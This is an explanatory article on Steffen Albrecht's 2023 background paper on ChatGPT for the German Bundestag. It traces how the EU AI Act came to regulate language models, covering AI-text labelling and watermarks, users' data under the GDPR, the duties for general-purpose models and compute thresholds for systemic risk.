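# Regulating language models: Steffen Albrecht's 2023 paper for the German Bundestag and the EU AI Act

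## What is the TAB paper, and does it give legislators policy options?

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) advises Germany's federal parliament and its committees on scientific and technical change. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely benefits, risks and social effects to inform political decisions. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) has run the office since 1990. In June 2023 the Bundestag's Committee for Education, Research and Technology Assessment voted unanimously to keep KIT in that role until 2028, according to the KIT press release *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023).

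Two months before that vote, on 21 April 2023, the same committee published a TAB background paper on language models, which are computer models trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. The paper dealt mainly with ChatGPT, the chatbot that the US company OpenAI had released in November 2022. In *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing"), Steffen Albrecht (2023) explained how such models work, their limits, who might use them and their possible effects. Members of parliament received the paper while the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and before any European law dealt specifically with language models.

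### Origin and method

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, and by early February 2023 it reportedly had 100 million monthly active users. The committee commissioned the study that same month, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024). The committee's rapporteur group on technology assessment ordered the study and wanted it to focus on the free version of ChatGPT. Albrecht also covered the successor model GPT-4 and related models from other companies.

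Technology assessment normally deals with long-term developments, but this paper was written quickly, and Albrecht is open about the resulting limitations. There was no time to commission the outside expert reports that TAB's studies usually include. Albrecht relied mainly on a literature search, supplemented by two online workshops, one on 1 February with staff of KIT's institute for technology assessment and one on 15 March with colleagues from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies. He also attended several events about ChatGPT. The scholarly literature was still thin except on technical questions, so the paper draws more than TAB usually does on social networks and online media. Albrecht likens this to crowdsourcing, because collecting knowledge, experience and critical questions quickly took priority over secure scientific evidence. The cut-off date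 for information was 24 March, with a few later additions. GPT-4 had come out only ten days before, and OpenAI had given no technical details about it.

Much of the material on applications and social effects therefore consists of early experience and informed opinion. The account of how the models work is better supported, because there was published research on that.

The committee discussed ChatGPT in public on 26 April, five days after the paper was published, and used the paper as the basis for the discussion. The agenda from the Bundestag (2023) lists seven invited experts, including Albrecht. Dirk Engling came from the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, and Tina Klüwer and Rasmus Rothe represented the KI Bundesverband, a German AI industry association. The other three were academics: Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt, Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg and Doris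 Weßels of the Kiel University of Applied Sciences. The committee had no bill on ChatGPT before it and took up the subject on its own initiative, whereas the other two items that morning were motions from parliamentary groups on which it had to give an opinion.

Two of the experts' written statements began by explaining the technology. Rothe, in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, told members that language models had been powerful for some time and that ChatGPT's simple chat interface had made them accessible to the general public. Klüwer (2023), in *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, started with what the term "artificial intelligence" covers. It was reasonable for a committee at that stage to order a paper that gave an overview of the subject.

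### Further questions

The paper mostly does not give legislators policy options, as Albrecht says on page 17. Because the technology was young and changing fast, the aim was less to formulate concrete options for action than to derive questions for further observation and study. The English summary in *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing* (Albrecht 2023) gives the same purpose. Albrecht expects that such broad research will later make it possible to judge which measures might be called for and which options are available.

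"Less" does not mean "not at all", however, and the place to look for advice is the closing chapter. Its title is "Weiterführende Fragen" (further questions), and it fills pages 87 to 90, four pages of a paper that runs to about ninety before the bibliography. It has four parts:

- **Regulation.** Albrecht asks whether there are acute gaps in the law until the AI Act takes effect, where they lie, and which measures under existing law could close them.
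- **Technical development.** Here the open question is whether developers can make the models smaller, partly to reduce their environmental footprint.
- **Exchange of knowledge.** This part has the most questions. Which skills do people need to use language models critically, and how can they best acquire them? How can teachers and others with practical experience pool it? What interdisciplinary knowledge is missing to open the "black boxes" of the models? And how can people talk publicly about what the technology can do without encouraging undesirable developments?
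- **Research policy.** Albrecht identifies gaps in knowledge, above all about how to test and compare AI systems and how to describe them in theory.

The statements between these questions differ considerably in weight. A reader who wants to know what TAB advised has to distinguish between what Albrecht endorses, raises as a possibility, and only reports from others.

Albrecht endorses only a few measures. He argues that because language models affect the foundations of how people process knowledge and live together, it appears appropriate for the state to set the conditions under which companies develop and use them. The public release of ChatGPT had already made some dangers of unregulated development clear. More transparency about data and model behaviour, a way to label or otherwise recognise AI output, and effective protection of users' data appear especially urgent. In the summary,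 he adds that cross-border initiatives such as the planned AI Act seem particularly suitable for setting limits without obstructing innovation. Albrecht words all of this cautiously ("appears", "seem") and states only goals, without specifying who would have to disclose what, to whom, or what should happen to a company that failed to do so.

Albrecht writes that public authorities might need guidelines for handling the new tools in their own fields, and that soft law, meaning non-binding rules such as guidelines and voluntary codes, might work quickly while the AI Act was still under negotiation. His two examples are a call for developers to discuss their systems more with other disciplines and society at large, and targeted funding for research on built-in bias and meaningful benchmarks, which could push development towards greater openness. The part on research policy adds that continuous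 monitoring can help to spot harmful developments early, and suggests that a close link between research and regulation could offset the competitive pressure on developers. These suggestions are the closest the chapter comes to policy options, since a German ministry could have acted on most of them without waiting for the EU. But Albrecht does not compare them, estimate their costs or rank them.

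In much of the rest, Albrecht reports what others have done or proposed. He mentions research on watermarks that identify AI-generated text and on tools against disinformation, and notes in a footnote that the US Federal Trade Commission was reminding AI companies of existing rules against unfair practices. The chapter's most explicit demand for legislation comes from the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, the American computing society, which wanted clear and enforceable government measures and laws to make the IT sector help cut emissions. Albrecht reports this recommendation without adopting it. He does the same with several public appeals of early 2023, among them the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and a petition for a "CERN" (after the European physics laboratory) for open-source AI research. He links to them in a footnote and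 comments only that the groups behind them apparently had very different intentions. Citing the paper as support for a pause or for a European model programme on the basis of that footnote would be a mistake.

### The AI Act in April 2023

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal was based on regulating AI according to the risk of its use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose strict duties on high-risk systems, such as software that decides school admissions or marks exams. People using a chatbot would have to be able to tell that it was a machine. Most other AI would face no new duties.

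In this design, a system's legal class depends largely on its intended purpose. That suits a program built to mark exams better than it suits a language model, because the same language model can mark exams, write advertisements or summarise court files, and its developer may not know which of these a customer has in mind. The Bundestag's Digital Committee saw this difficulty and, in its questions to experts before a hearing on 24 May, asked whether the risk-based approach suited generative AI at all (*Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Generative Künstliche Intelligenz“*, 2023). As an alternative, the committee named an analysis of systemic risks modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

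The answer was still open, because an EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The Council had settled its position in December 2022, but the Parliament did not vote on its position until June 2023. Only then could the two negotiate a final text. The Science Media Center (2023) held a press briefing on 7 December 2023 to discuss the outcome of these talks, but had to improvise because there was no outcome yet.

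The Bundestag had no vote on the AI Act, but it could press the federal government to take a certain position in the Council, and it could act within Germany through existing law, funding or guidelines. Albrecht's suggestions about soft law and research could help with action in Germany, but he offers very little on what position to press for in the Council. He says that the AI Act is a suitable way to regulate language models and which needs are urgent, but not which wording Germany should support.

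### The honest broker

In *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*, an essay on what ChatGPT means for science and for technology assessment, Albrecht (2024) gives two reasons for the TAB paper's restraint on policy options. First, at such an early point, an overview of the available findings from as many perspectives as possible mattered more than identifying options. Second, technology assessment aims to look at opportunities and risks with as little bias as possible, and should act as a non-partisan "honest broker" to counter hype, exaggerated expectations and one-sided capture.

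Non-partisanship is also necessary for an office like TAB to do its job. The agenda for 26 April lists rapporteurs from six parliamentary groups, from the socialist Left to the right-wing AfD. If TAB seemed to be allied with one group, the others would have little reason to trust its next study.

The limited evidence was another reason for restraint, since detailed options based on what people knew in March 2023 might have become outdated. The federal government said in a written answer, printed by the Bundestag in 2023, that scientific information on ChatGPT did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of its opportunities and risks. A year after ChatGPT's release, Albrecht still considered it impossible to foresee how far the social effects outlined in the paper would occur.

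There is a good case for giving legislators options, partly because of the idea of the honest broker itself. The term goes back to the political scientist Roger Pielke. His 2007 book *The Honest Broker* contrasts the issue advocate, who argues for one course of action, with the honest broker, who widens or clarifies the range of choices and leaves the decision to politicians. By that definition, TAB could have set out three or four ways to make AI output recognisable, with the arguments for and against each, and remained impartial as long as it didn't recommend one. The paper is not neutral throughout anyway, since calling three needs especially urgent is a judgement about priorities.

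Although evidence was scarce at the time, governments could still change the text of the AI Act. Doris Weßels, one of the experts at the April session, made a concrete proposal in a later statement to the Bundestag. Weßels argued that responsibilities in the German political system were too scattered for quick reactions, and proposed a new unit across the ministries to monitor generative AI continuously and steer its development promptly. This proposal gives members of parliament more to work with than a call for "greater transparency", because they can ask what the unit would cost, what powers it would have and whether it would duplicate existing bodies.

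TAB produced the paper in under three months without outside reports, so its decision not to recommend a course of action is easy to defend. The lack of worked-out alternatives is harder to defend, at least for the three needs that Albrecht had already called urgent. Albrecht took a firmer position in the 2024 essay than in April 2023, writing that cooperation between people and AI text generators requires new rules, both in legislation and as standards, benchmarks and guidelines for good scientific practice. However, Albrecht was discussing scientific work and did not specify what the rules should contain.

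## What did the paper say about labelling and users' data, and what does the law now require?

Two of the three needs that Albrecht called urgent are that people who use language models or read their output can recognise AI text and that their data is safe. In April 2023, no general rule required anyone to label AI text, but data protection law already applied to ChatGPT. An Italian authority had used that law to block the service three weeks before the TAB paper came out.

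### Labelling and detection in 2023

Albrecht covers the labelling of AI text in a few lines. Following the legal scholar Thomas Hoeren, he says there was in principle no duty to label it. Any obligation depended on the operator's terms of use and the rules of the setting in which someone used the text. For example, exam regulations might require a student to declare the use of ChatGPT, while a website could publish the same text without disclosing its origin.

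Where a duty did exist, it was hard to enforce. Software can find plagiarism by comparing a copied passage with the original, but Albrecht found no tool that reliably recognised text from a language model. A Bavarian centre for remote examinations advised against using detection tools on students' work. Nobody could verify how the tools worked, so their results would not stand up legally, and there were data protection objections. The German press code and the states' media treaty set labelling duties and professional standards for journalism, but Albrecht left open how to ensure that publishers followed them once software wrote the articles.

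One possible solution, still under development at the time, was to build a recognisable signal, or watermark, into the text itself. Albrecht cites a method by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues change the scores just before the draw:

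1. The software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a function that produces a seemingly random number.
2. This number determines how the software splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, for instance half and half. After a different token, the split is different.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws a token as usual. Where several words fit about equally well, the bonus tips the choice towards a green one. Where only one word fits, as at the end of a set phrase, the model will usually choose it even if it is red.

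A reader sees ordinary text. Anyone who has the key can reconstruct the lists, without access to the model, and count the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens in the text and G the number of green ones, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the number expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 green tokens. A text of that length with 140 has a z of about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest classifying a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which happens for about three in 100,000 texts without a watermark.

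The formula also shows where the method is weak. If someone rewrites half of this text in their own words, that half falls back to the chance level. The count drops to about 120 and z to 2.8, which is too low for the detector to find the watermark. In a text of 1,000 tokens, rewriting half would still leave z at 6.3. The method therefore works much better on long texts than on short answers. It also works poorly when the text leaves the model little choice of words. The company running the model has to apply the watermark, and users who download an open model can switch it off.

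In a follow-up study, also from 2023, Kirchenbauer's group found that after people had thoroughly paraphrased a text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it. But in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) trained language models to remove watermarks by paraphrasing. The paraphrases evaded every watermark tested, and training against one method also helped against others. Watermarks can identify long, lightly edited texts from companies that cooperate, but they offer little protection against someone trying to deceive.

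### From Article 52 to Article 50

When Albrecht wrote, the planned AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 52 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, barely addressed text. They covered chatbots that people might mistake for humans, and deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Neither rule covered a newspaper article written by ChatGPT.

In May 2023 the European Parliament's committees backed an additional provision for generative AI, which became known as the "ChatGPT rule". In *Stellungnahme*, a statement for the Bundestag's Digital Committee, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) welcomed its transparency duty as a step in the right direction but noted that it covered only what providers owe their users. Hacker argued that in some cases users should also have duties towards the people who receive their texts, to counter fake news and misinformation. Article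 50 of the final Act includes such a duty.

| Duty | Who must comply | 2021 proposal (Article 52) | Law today (Article 50) | Main exceptions today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that one is dealing with an AI | Provider | Yes | Yes | The AI is obvious; some law enforcement systems |
| Machine-readable marking of output | Provider | No | Yes, including text | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; law enforcement |
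| Visible label on deepfakes | Deployer | Yes | Yes | Law enforcement; lighter rules for art, satire and fiction |
| Visible label on text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | No | Yes | Human review or editorial control, together with editorial responsibility; law enforcement |

The marking duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider must also give people a way to detect the mark. Readers see the result only if they choose to check a text, so the mark does not help those who suspect nothing. Correcting a text's grammar or translating it does not trigger the duty, but summarising it does, as does rewriting it in a way that changes its style and meaning. Computer code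 is exempt. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, a qualification that matters a good deal for text.

The labelling duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally. It covers only text that is open to a fairly large, indeterminate group of readers and informs them about something relevant to society at large, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. It doesn't cover novels, most advertising, or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

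Even a text that meets all these conditions needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission interprets this exception fairly strictly in its guidelines. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system does not count. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies. The public must also be able to find out easily who is responsible. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

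The exception has a sensible basis, since a publisher who has checked a text and takes responsibility for it can be held to account whether or not software wrote the first draft. But it also means that readers can't conclude from a missing label that a human wrote the text.

### The code of practice and the dates

A voluntary code, published in its final form on 10 June 2026, gives companies the technical details. Independent experts drafted it, with one section on marking for providers and another on labelling for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign have to show by other means that their measures are adequate.

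About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists 95 signatories for the section on marking, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, the French developer Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The developers xAI and DeepSeek were not on that list, but the legal duty also applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

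The code improves on the situation in 2023 mainly by widening access to detection. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, signatories must offer detection either as a public standard or as a free tool. Fact-checkers, who have had to upload images by hand to each company's system, could now build tools that check them automatically. But the code counts watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms and restricts access to specialists, the law firm PLMJ reports. A teacher with a suspicious essay may therefore still have no dependable tool. Albrecht described the same problem in 2023, though a legal duty now supports the search for a solution.

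According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, an earlier draft of the code also let providers keep fingerprints or logs of their text output, so that they could later check whether a text had come from their system. This avoids the weakness of watermarks in short texts, but a log of everything a chatbot has written can reveal a lot about its users. The Commission's guidelines permit logging, but providers should not process information about who created the content, and must delete other personal data once detection is complete.

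Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to introduce marking, so that duty now covers both old and new systems. Deployers need not label texts they published before 2 August, but they must label an older AI text if they publish it now and no exception applies. A company that violates these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

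### Two cases from the paper

From November 2022, the US technology site CNET used an AI system to write advice articles on personal finance. Albrecht reports that the articles carried no AI label and that most contained errors or plagiarism. Readers who opened the byline could, however, find a note about automation, and CNET's editor-in-chief said that editors had worked on the drafts before publication. One article gave the yearly interest on $10,000 in a savings account at 3% as $10,300, when the correct figure is $300. CNET stopped the practice after other media wrote about it, and eventually corrected 41 of 77 articles.

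If a publisher in the EU did the same today, the provider of the AI system would have to mark the text. A publisher that had built the system itself would be both provider and deployer. Whether the text also needed a visible label would depend first on whether savings advice is a matter of public interest, which is likely but not certain. The Commission counts consumer safety and economic developments that may be the subject of public debate as matters of public interest, and gives a lifestyle article on diets and disease as an example, but an explanation of compound interest is hardly a subject of public debate.

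If the rule applies, a publisher could leave out the label only if its editors had really checked the facts. That would be difficult to argue here, because more than half the articles contained errors. The note behind the byline would not have counted as a label, because the Commission does not accept information that readers can easily overlook. Even a proper label would not have made the articles correct. Albrecht mentions another American publisher, the Arena Group, where experts found mistakes in health articles that carried an AI label.

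In the other case, Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research used ChatGPT to answer a written question from Nicole Gohlke, a Left party member of the Bundestag, and disclosed this only afterwards.

OpenAI would now have to mark such a text, although the mark might not survive editing by officials. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI would not apply, because Gohlke was corresponding with a ministry and not with the chatbot. The remaining duty is the one on deployers to label published text. The ministry counts as a deployer because the Act covers public authorities. It could argue that it was writing to one person, and the Commission exempts professional correspondence. But the rule probably covers these answers, because the Bundestag publishes them, as the ministry knows, and they exist partly so that the public can see what the government is doing.

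The ministry would probably still be exempt from the duty. The Commission's example of adequate review is a public safety warning that an official approves before an agency sends it out. If ministry officials had checked the substance of the answer and the ministry took responsibility for it, Article 50 would not require them to tell Gohlke or anyone else that ChatGPT had written it. The Act therefore does little to help a member of parliament find out whether the government itself has considered her question.

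### Users' data

Albrecht separates two data protection problems. The first is that developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, some of which is bound to contain personal information. After training, nobody can easily check which data a model contains, or correct or delete them, yet researchers have extracted training data from models. The second concerns what users type in. OpenAI's privacy policy was detailed but vague about how the company might use these entries, and some companies had forbidden their staff to use ChatGPT. Schools could use it only if no personal data reached the system, so some schools used a teacher's account or invented user details.

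At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Albrecht mentions the lack of proper age checks as one reason. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not informed people adequately and had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data for training. The service returned on 28 April, a week after the TAB paper was published. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy information, given users a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI challenged in court.

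The authority could move this quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, applies to personal data whatever the technology. A company needs a legal basis for using such data, must inform the people concerned, and must respond when they ask for access, correction or deletion. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. Its Article 50 gives people information about whether a text came from an AI system or whether they are talking to one, but they still depend on the GDPR for control over the data they enter.

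The GDPR has not solved the difficult problem of deleting data from a trained model. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, clarified that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR can apply to the model itself. In July 2026 the Board and the Commission were still preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

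Albrecht asked whether existing law could close acute gaps until the AI Act took effect. The Italian case shows that it could to a considerable extent for users' data. The authority obtained concrete changes within a month, more than three years before Article 50 applied. Existing law could also help in some cases of hidden AI use. Albrecht describes a company that tried out GPT-3 in an online community for people with mental illness, apparently without properly informing them. In the EU, the GDPR's strict rules on health data would have been an obvious starting point. Consumer law also forbids traders to mislead customers about a service's main characteristics, and the Commission notes that these can include the fact that an AI provides the service.

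None of these laws contained a general duty to label published AI text, and no such duty applied until August 2026. Even now, it largely does not cover the ministry's answer to Gohlke. The federal government does not need an EU law to require labelling in such cases. In 2023, it could have instructed its ministries to disclose AI text in their answers to parliament, using the kind of guidelines for public authorities that Albrecht had suggested.

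## How did the paper expect the AI Act to handle language models, and what did the Act do?

Albrecht gives the AI Act only a few sentences. He calls cross-border rules of this kind especially suitable, expects the Act to cover language models, and notes that the Commission's 2021 draft would class AI in education as high-risk and regulate it strictly. He does not propose a separate legal class for models that can serve many purposes. He comes closest to saying how the law should work in his summary, where he remarks that one can weigh the opportunities and risks of these systems only in the context of specific uses.

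That remark suits a law that regulates AI by its intended use. But the same summary lists spam, phishing attacks and targeted disinformation among the risks under discussion, and no company would declare any of these as the intended purpose of its model.

Rules tied to use also place duties on companies that may lack the information to meet them. Suppose a company builds an essay-marking program on top of GPT-4. The program is high-risk, so the company has to show that it works accurately and that someone has checked the data for bias. OpenAI has most of the information the company needs for this. Under the 2021 draft, OpenAI would have had hardly any duties unless it offered the model for marking exams itself, and the company would have had no clear right to the information.

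The final Act keeps the rules for uses of AI and adds separate duties for "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their products. The EU agreed on this after a year of negotiations.

### The dispute over models

The Council made the first attempt in its position of 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. It wanted to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, but left the details for the Commission to decide later. A provider could avoid these duties if, in good faith, it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions.

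The European Parliament's position of June 2023 went further by including duties for developers of "foundation models", then a common term for large models that serve as a basis for many applications. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, check their training data, document the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

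On 24 May, shortly before that vote, the Bundestag's Digital Committee heard eight experts and representatives of two federal authorities. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records a clear division over whether the law should regulate models themselves or only how people use them.

Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, compared the draft to a rule that makes every computer manufacturer answer for the nasty letters people might write on its machines. He said his company could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with a model. Rasmus Rothe of the KI Bundesverband said he had used a model to write a birthday card, and others could use the same kind of model to spread fake news. He preferred self-certification and private testing bodies because he expected any detailed rule to be out of date in a few years. Both warned that small European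 companies would suffer most from the cost of compliance. The law professor Philipp Hacker agreed, and feared the rules could leave the market to Google and Microsoft. He wanted a few minimum standards for all models, with most of the rules applying to high-risk uses, and a right to information for everyone along the supply chain.

On the other side, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford argued that some risks are in the model itself. She compared a foundation model to clay: if the clay is toxic, it matters little whether a potter makes a vase or an ashtray. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI rejected the claim that developers could not foresee the risks, since OpenAI itself had described many of GPT-4's. A model that invents facts is not suitable for medical diagnosis, and a biased one is not suitable for recruitment. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam thought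 it impossible to predict all risks, and concluded that developers should monitor them continuously after release and let independent experts audit the models.

Andrulis's objection is convincing for predictions about customers' behaviour, but it does not apply to information about the model, which only the developer has. He himself complained that American companies no longer revealed how large their models were. Muller's examples also mainly support disclosure, because a hospital or an employer can avoid an unsuitable model if it knows about the flaws. Wachter's argument supports requiring more than disclosure, since a customer who learns that the training data are biased often can't repair the model. There was more agreement on transparency than the comparisons suggest, and the dispute was about whether developers should also have to reduce risks.

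The committee's chair, Tabea Rößner, mentioned TAB's paper in her introduction, so members knew of it. The mention does not show that the paper influenced anyone's position.

On 15 November 2023, Anna Christmann of the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs told the Bundestag's Digital Committee that the German government wanted the law to distinguish between developing a model and using it (*Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung*, 2023). She said developers should meet transparency rules and provide some general information, while the core of the AI Act should apply to uses. This is quite close to Albrecht's paper, which calls for more transparency and ties risk assessment to specific uses, though no source shows a connection.

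The conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, proposed a motion asking the government to negotiate for rules more favourable to innovation. Reinhard Brandl, one of its members, pointed out that 73% of large models came from the United States and 15% from China, and argued that Europe should worry more about getting models of its own than about regulating the few it had. The governing parties rejected the motion, with the liberal FDP objecting that it neglected civil rights. The Left criticised the plan to take job advertising systems off the high-risk list. Joana Cotar, a member without a party group, confronted the government with criticism from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who feared that Germany and France were undermining the negotiations in order to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann did not really answer the accusation, replying that Germany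 wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for companies developing AI in Europe.

A few days later, an informal paper became public in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of a model's capabilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. The argument for this was that nobody yet knew which rules would work, and that a code is easier to change than a law. But Albrecht had already reported that OpenAI published parts of a model card for GPT-4 and refused to disclose the number of parameters or details about the training data, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary model cards.

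The negotiators reached an agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. Under it, all providers of general-purpose models would have legally binding transparency duties, and providers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce risks. The three governments' codes remained as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law.

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

Article 53 contains the duties for all general-purpose models. A provider must:

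- keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there under Article 54.

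The documentation has to include the number of parameters, the model's architecture, the origin of the training data, the computing power used and the known or estimated energy consumption. OpenAI withheld almost exactly these details for GPT-4. The researchers whose criticism Albrecht reports wanted the data for their own work, but the documentation goes to authorities, which must keep trade secrets confidential. A university researcher still has no right to learn how large a commercial model is. The company with the essay-marking program, however, can now demand the information it needs from the model's provider.

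Only the training-data summary is public. Under the Commission's template, providers are asked to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of internet domains they collected data from, ranked by amount of content. A newspaper publisher can learn from this whether a developer has made heavy use of its website, but not which articles the developer copied.

Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, based on a 2019 EU directive, lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has reserved this use. Albrecht found it unclear whether training a language model counted as such analysis, and newspaper publishers disputed that it did. The AI Act requires providers to identify and respect these reservations, wherever they train the model. This requirement implies that the exception can apply to training, but the Act leaves the courts to decide how far the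 exception reaches. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in favour of GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, finding that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce.

In the Bundestag motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) and their Left party group want to reverse the present rule, so that developers could use protected works only with permission and for appropriate payment. They argue that the exception was designed for other uses and does not address how AI output competes with the people whose work went into the model. Requiring permission for every work would give authors more control, but permission would be very difficult to obtain for a dataset of millions of web pages, and the requirement would probably favour developers who can afford large licensing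 deals.

Providers of open-source models do not have to supply the documentation for authorities or for other companies. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and architecture and let others freely use, change and share it. Meta's first LLaMA model, which is in Albrecht's overview, would not have qualified because Meta licensed it only for non-commercial research. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

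In the Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce the risks they identify. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act departs from Albrecht's remark that risks depend on specific uses, because these duties apply before anyone has decided how to use the model.

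### Which models pose a systemic risk?

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for treating a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is only a guide, and a model that needed more computing power but can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose.

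For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, calculating the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about four more. Albrecht's paper has a table of large models that lists the two numbers used in the formula, the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

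| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous-supreme | Aleph Alpha | 70 billion | 588 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5% |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 6% |
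| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| GLaM | Google | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ (too high) | 115% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | not published | not published | unknown | unknown |

GPT-3 would count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guide value, but it is about 32 times below the threshold for systemic risk, and PaLM is about four times below it. Aleph Alpha's model, which was central to the German debate, is about 40 times below the threshold, so the final Act's strictest duties would not have applied to it.

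GLaM's estimate exceeds the threshold only because the formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. GLaM consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Google, this amounts to about 97 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters, which lowers the estimate to 9.3 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that Google trained GLaM on all 1.6 trillion tokens in the dataset. Albrecht also writes that training GLaM reportedly took only a third of the energy needed for GPT-3, which would be hard to explain if it had taken 37 times as many operations.

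Albrecht could only enter question marks for GPT-4. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated from indirect evidence that training the model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put it above the threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this in 2023. Article 52 now requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold.

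The main criticism of such thresholds is that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a worse one of how dangerous it is. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla, both in the table, with about the same computing power, but Chinchilla did better on most tests because it was a smaller network trained on much more text. As methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. They can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it calculate for longer, which does not count as training.

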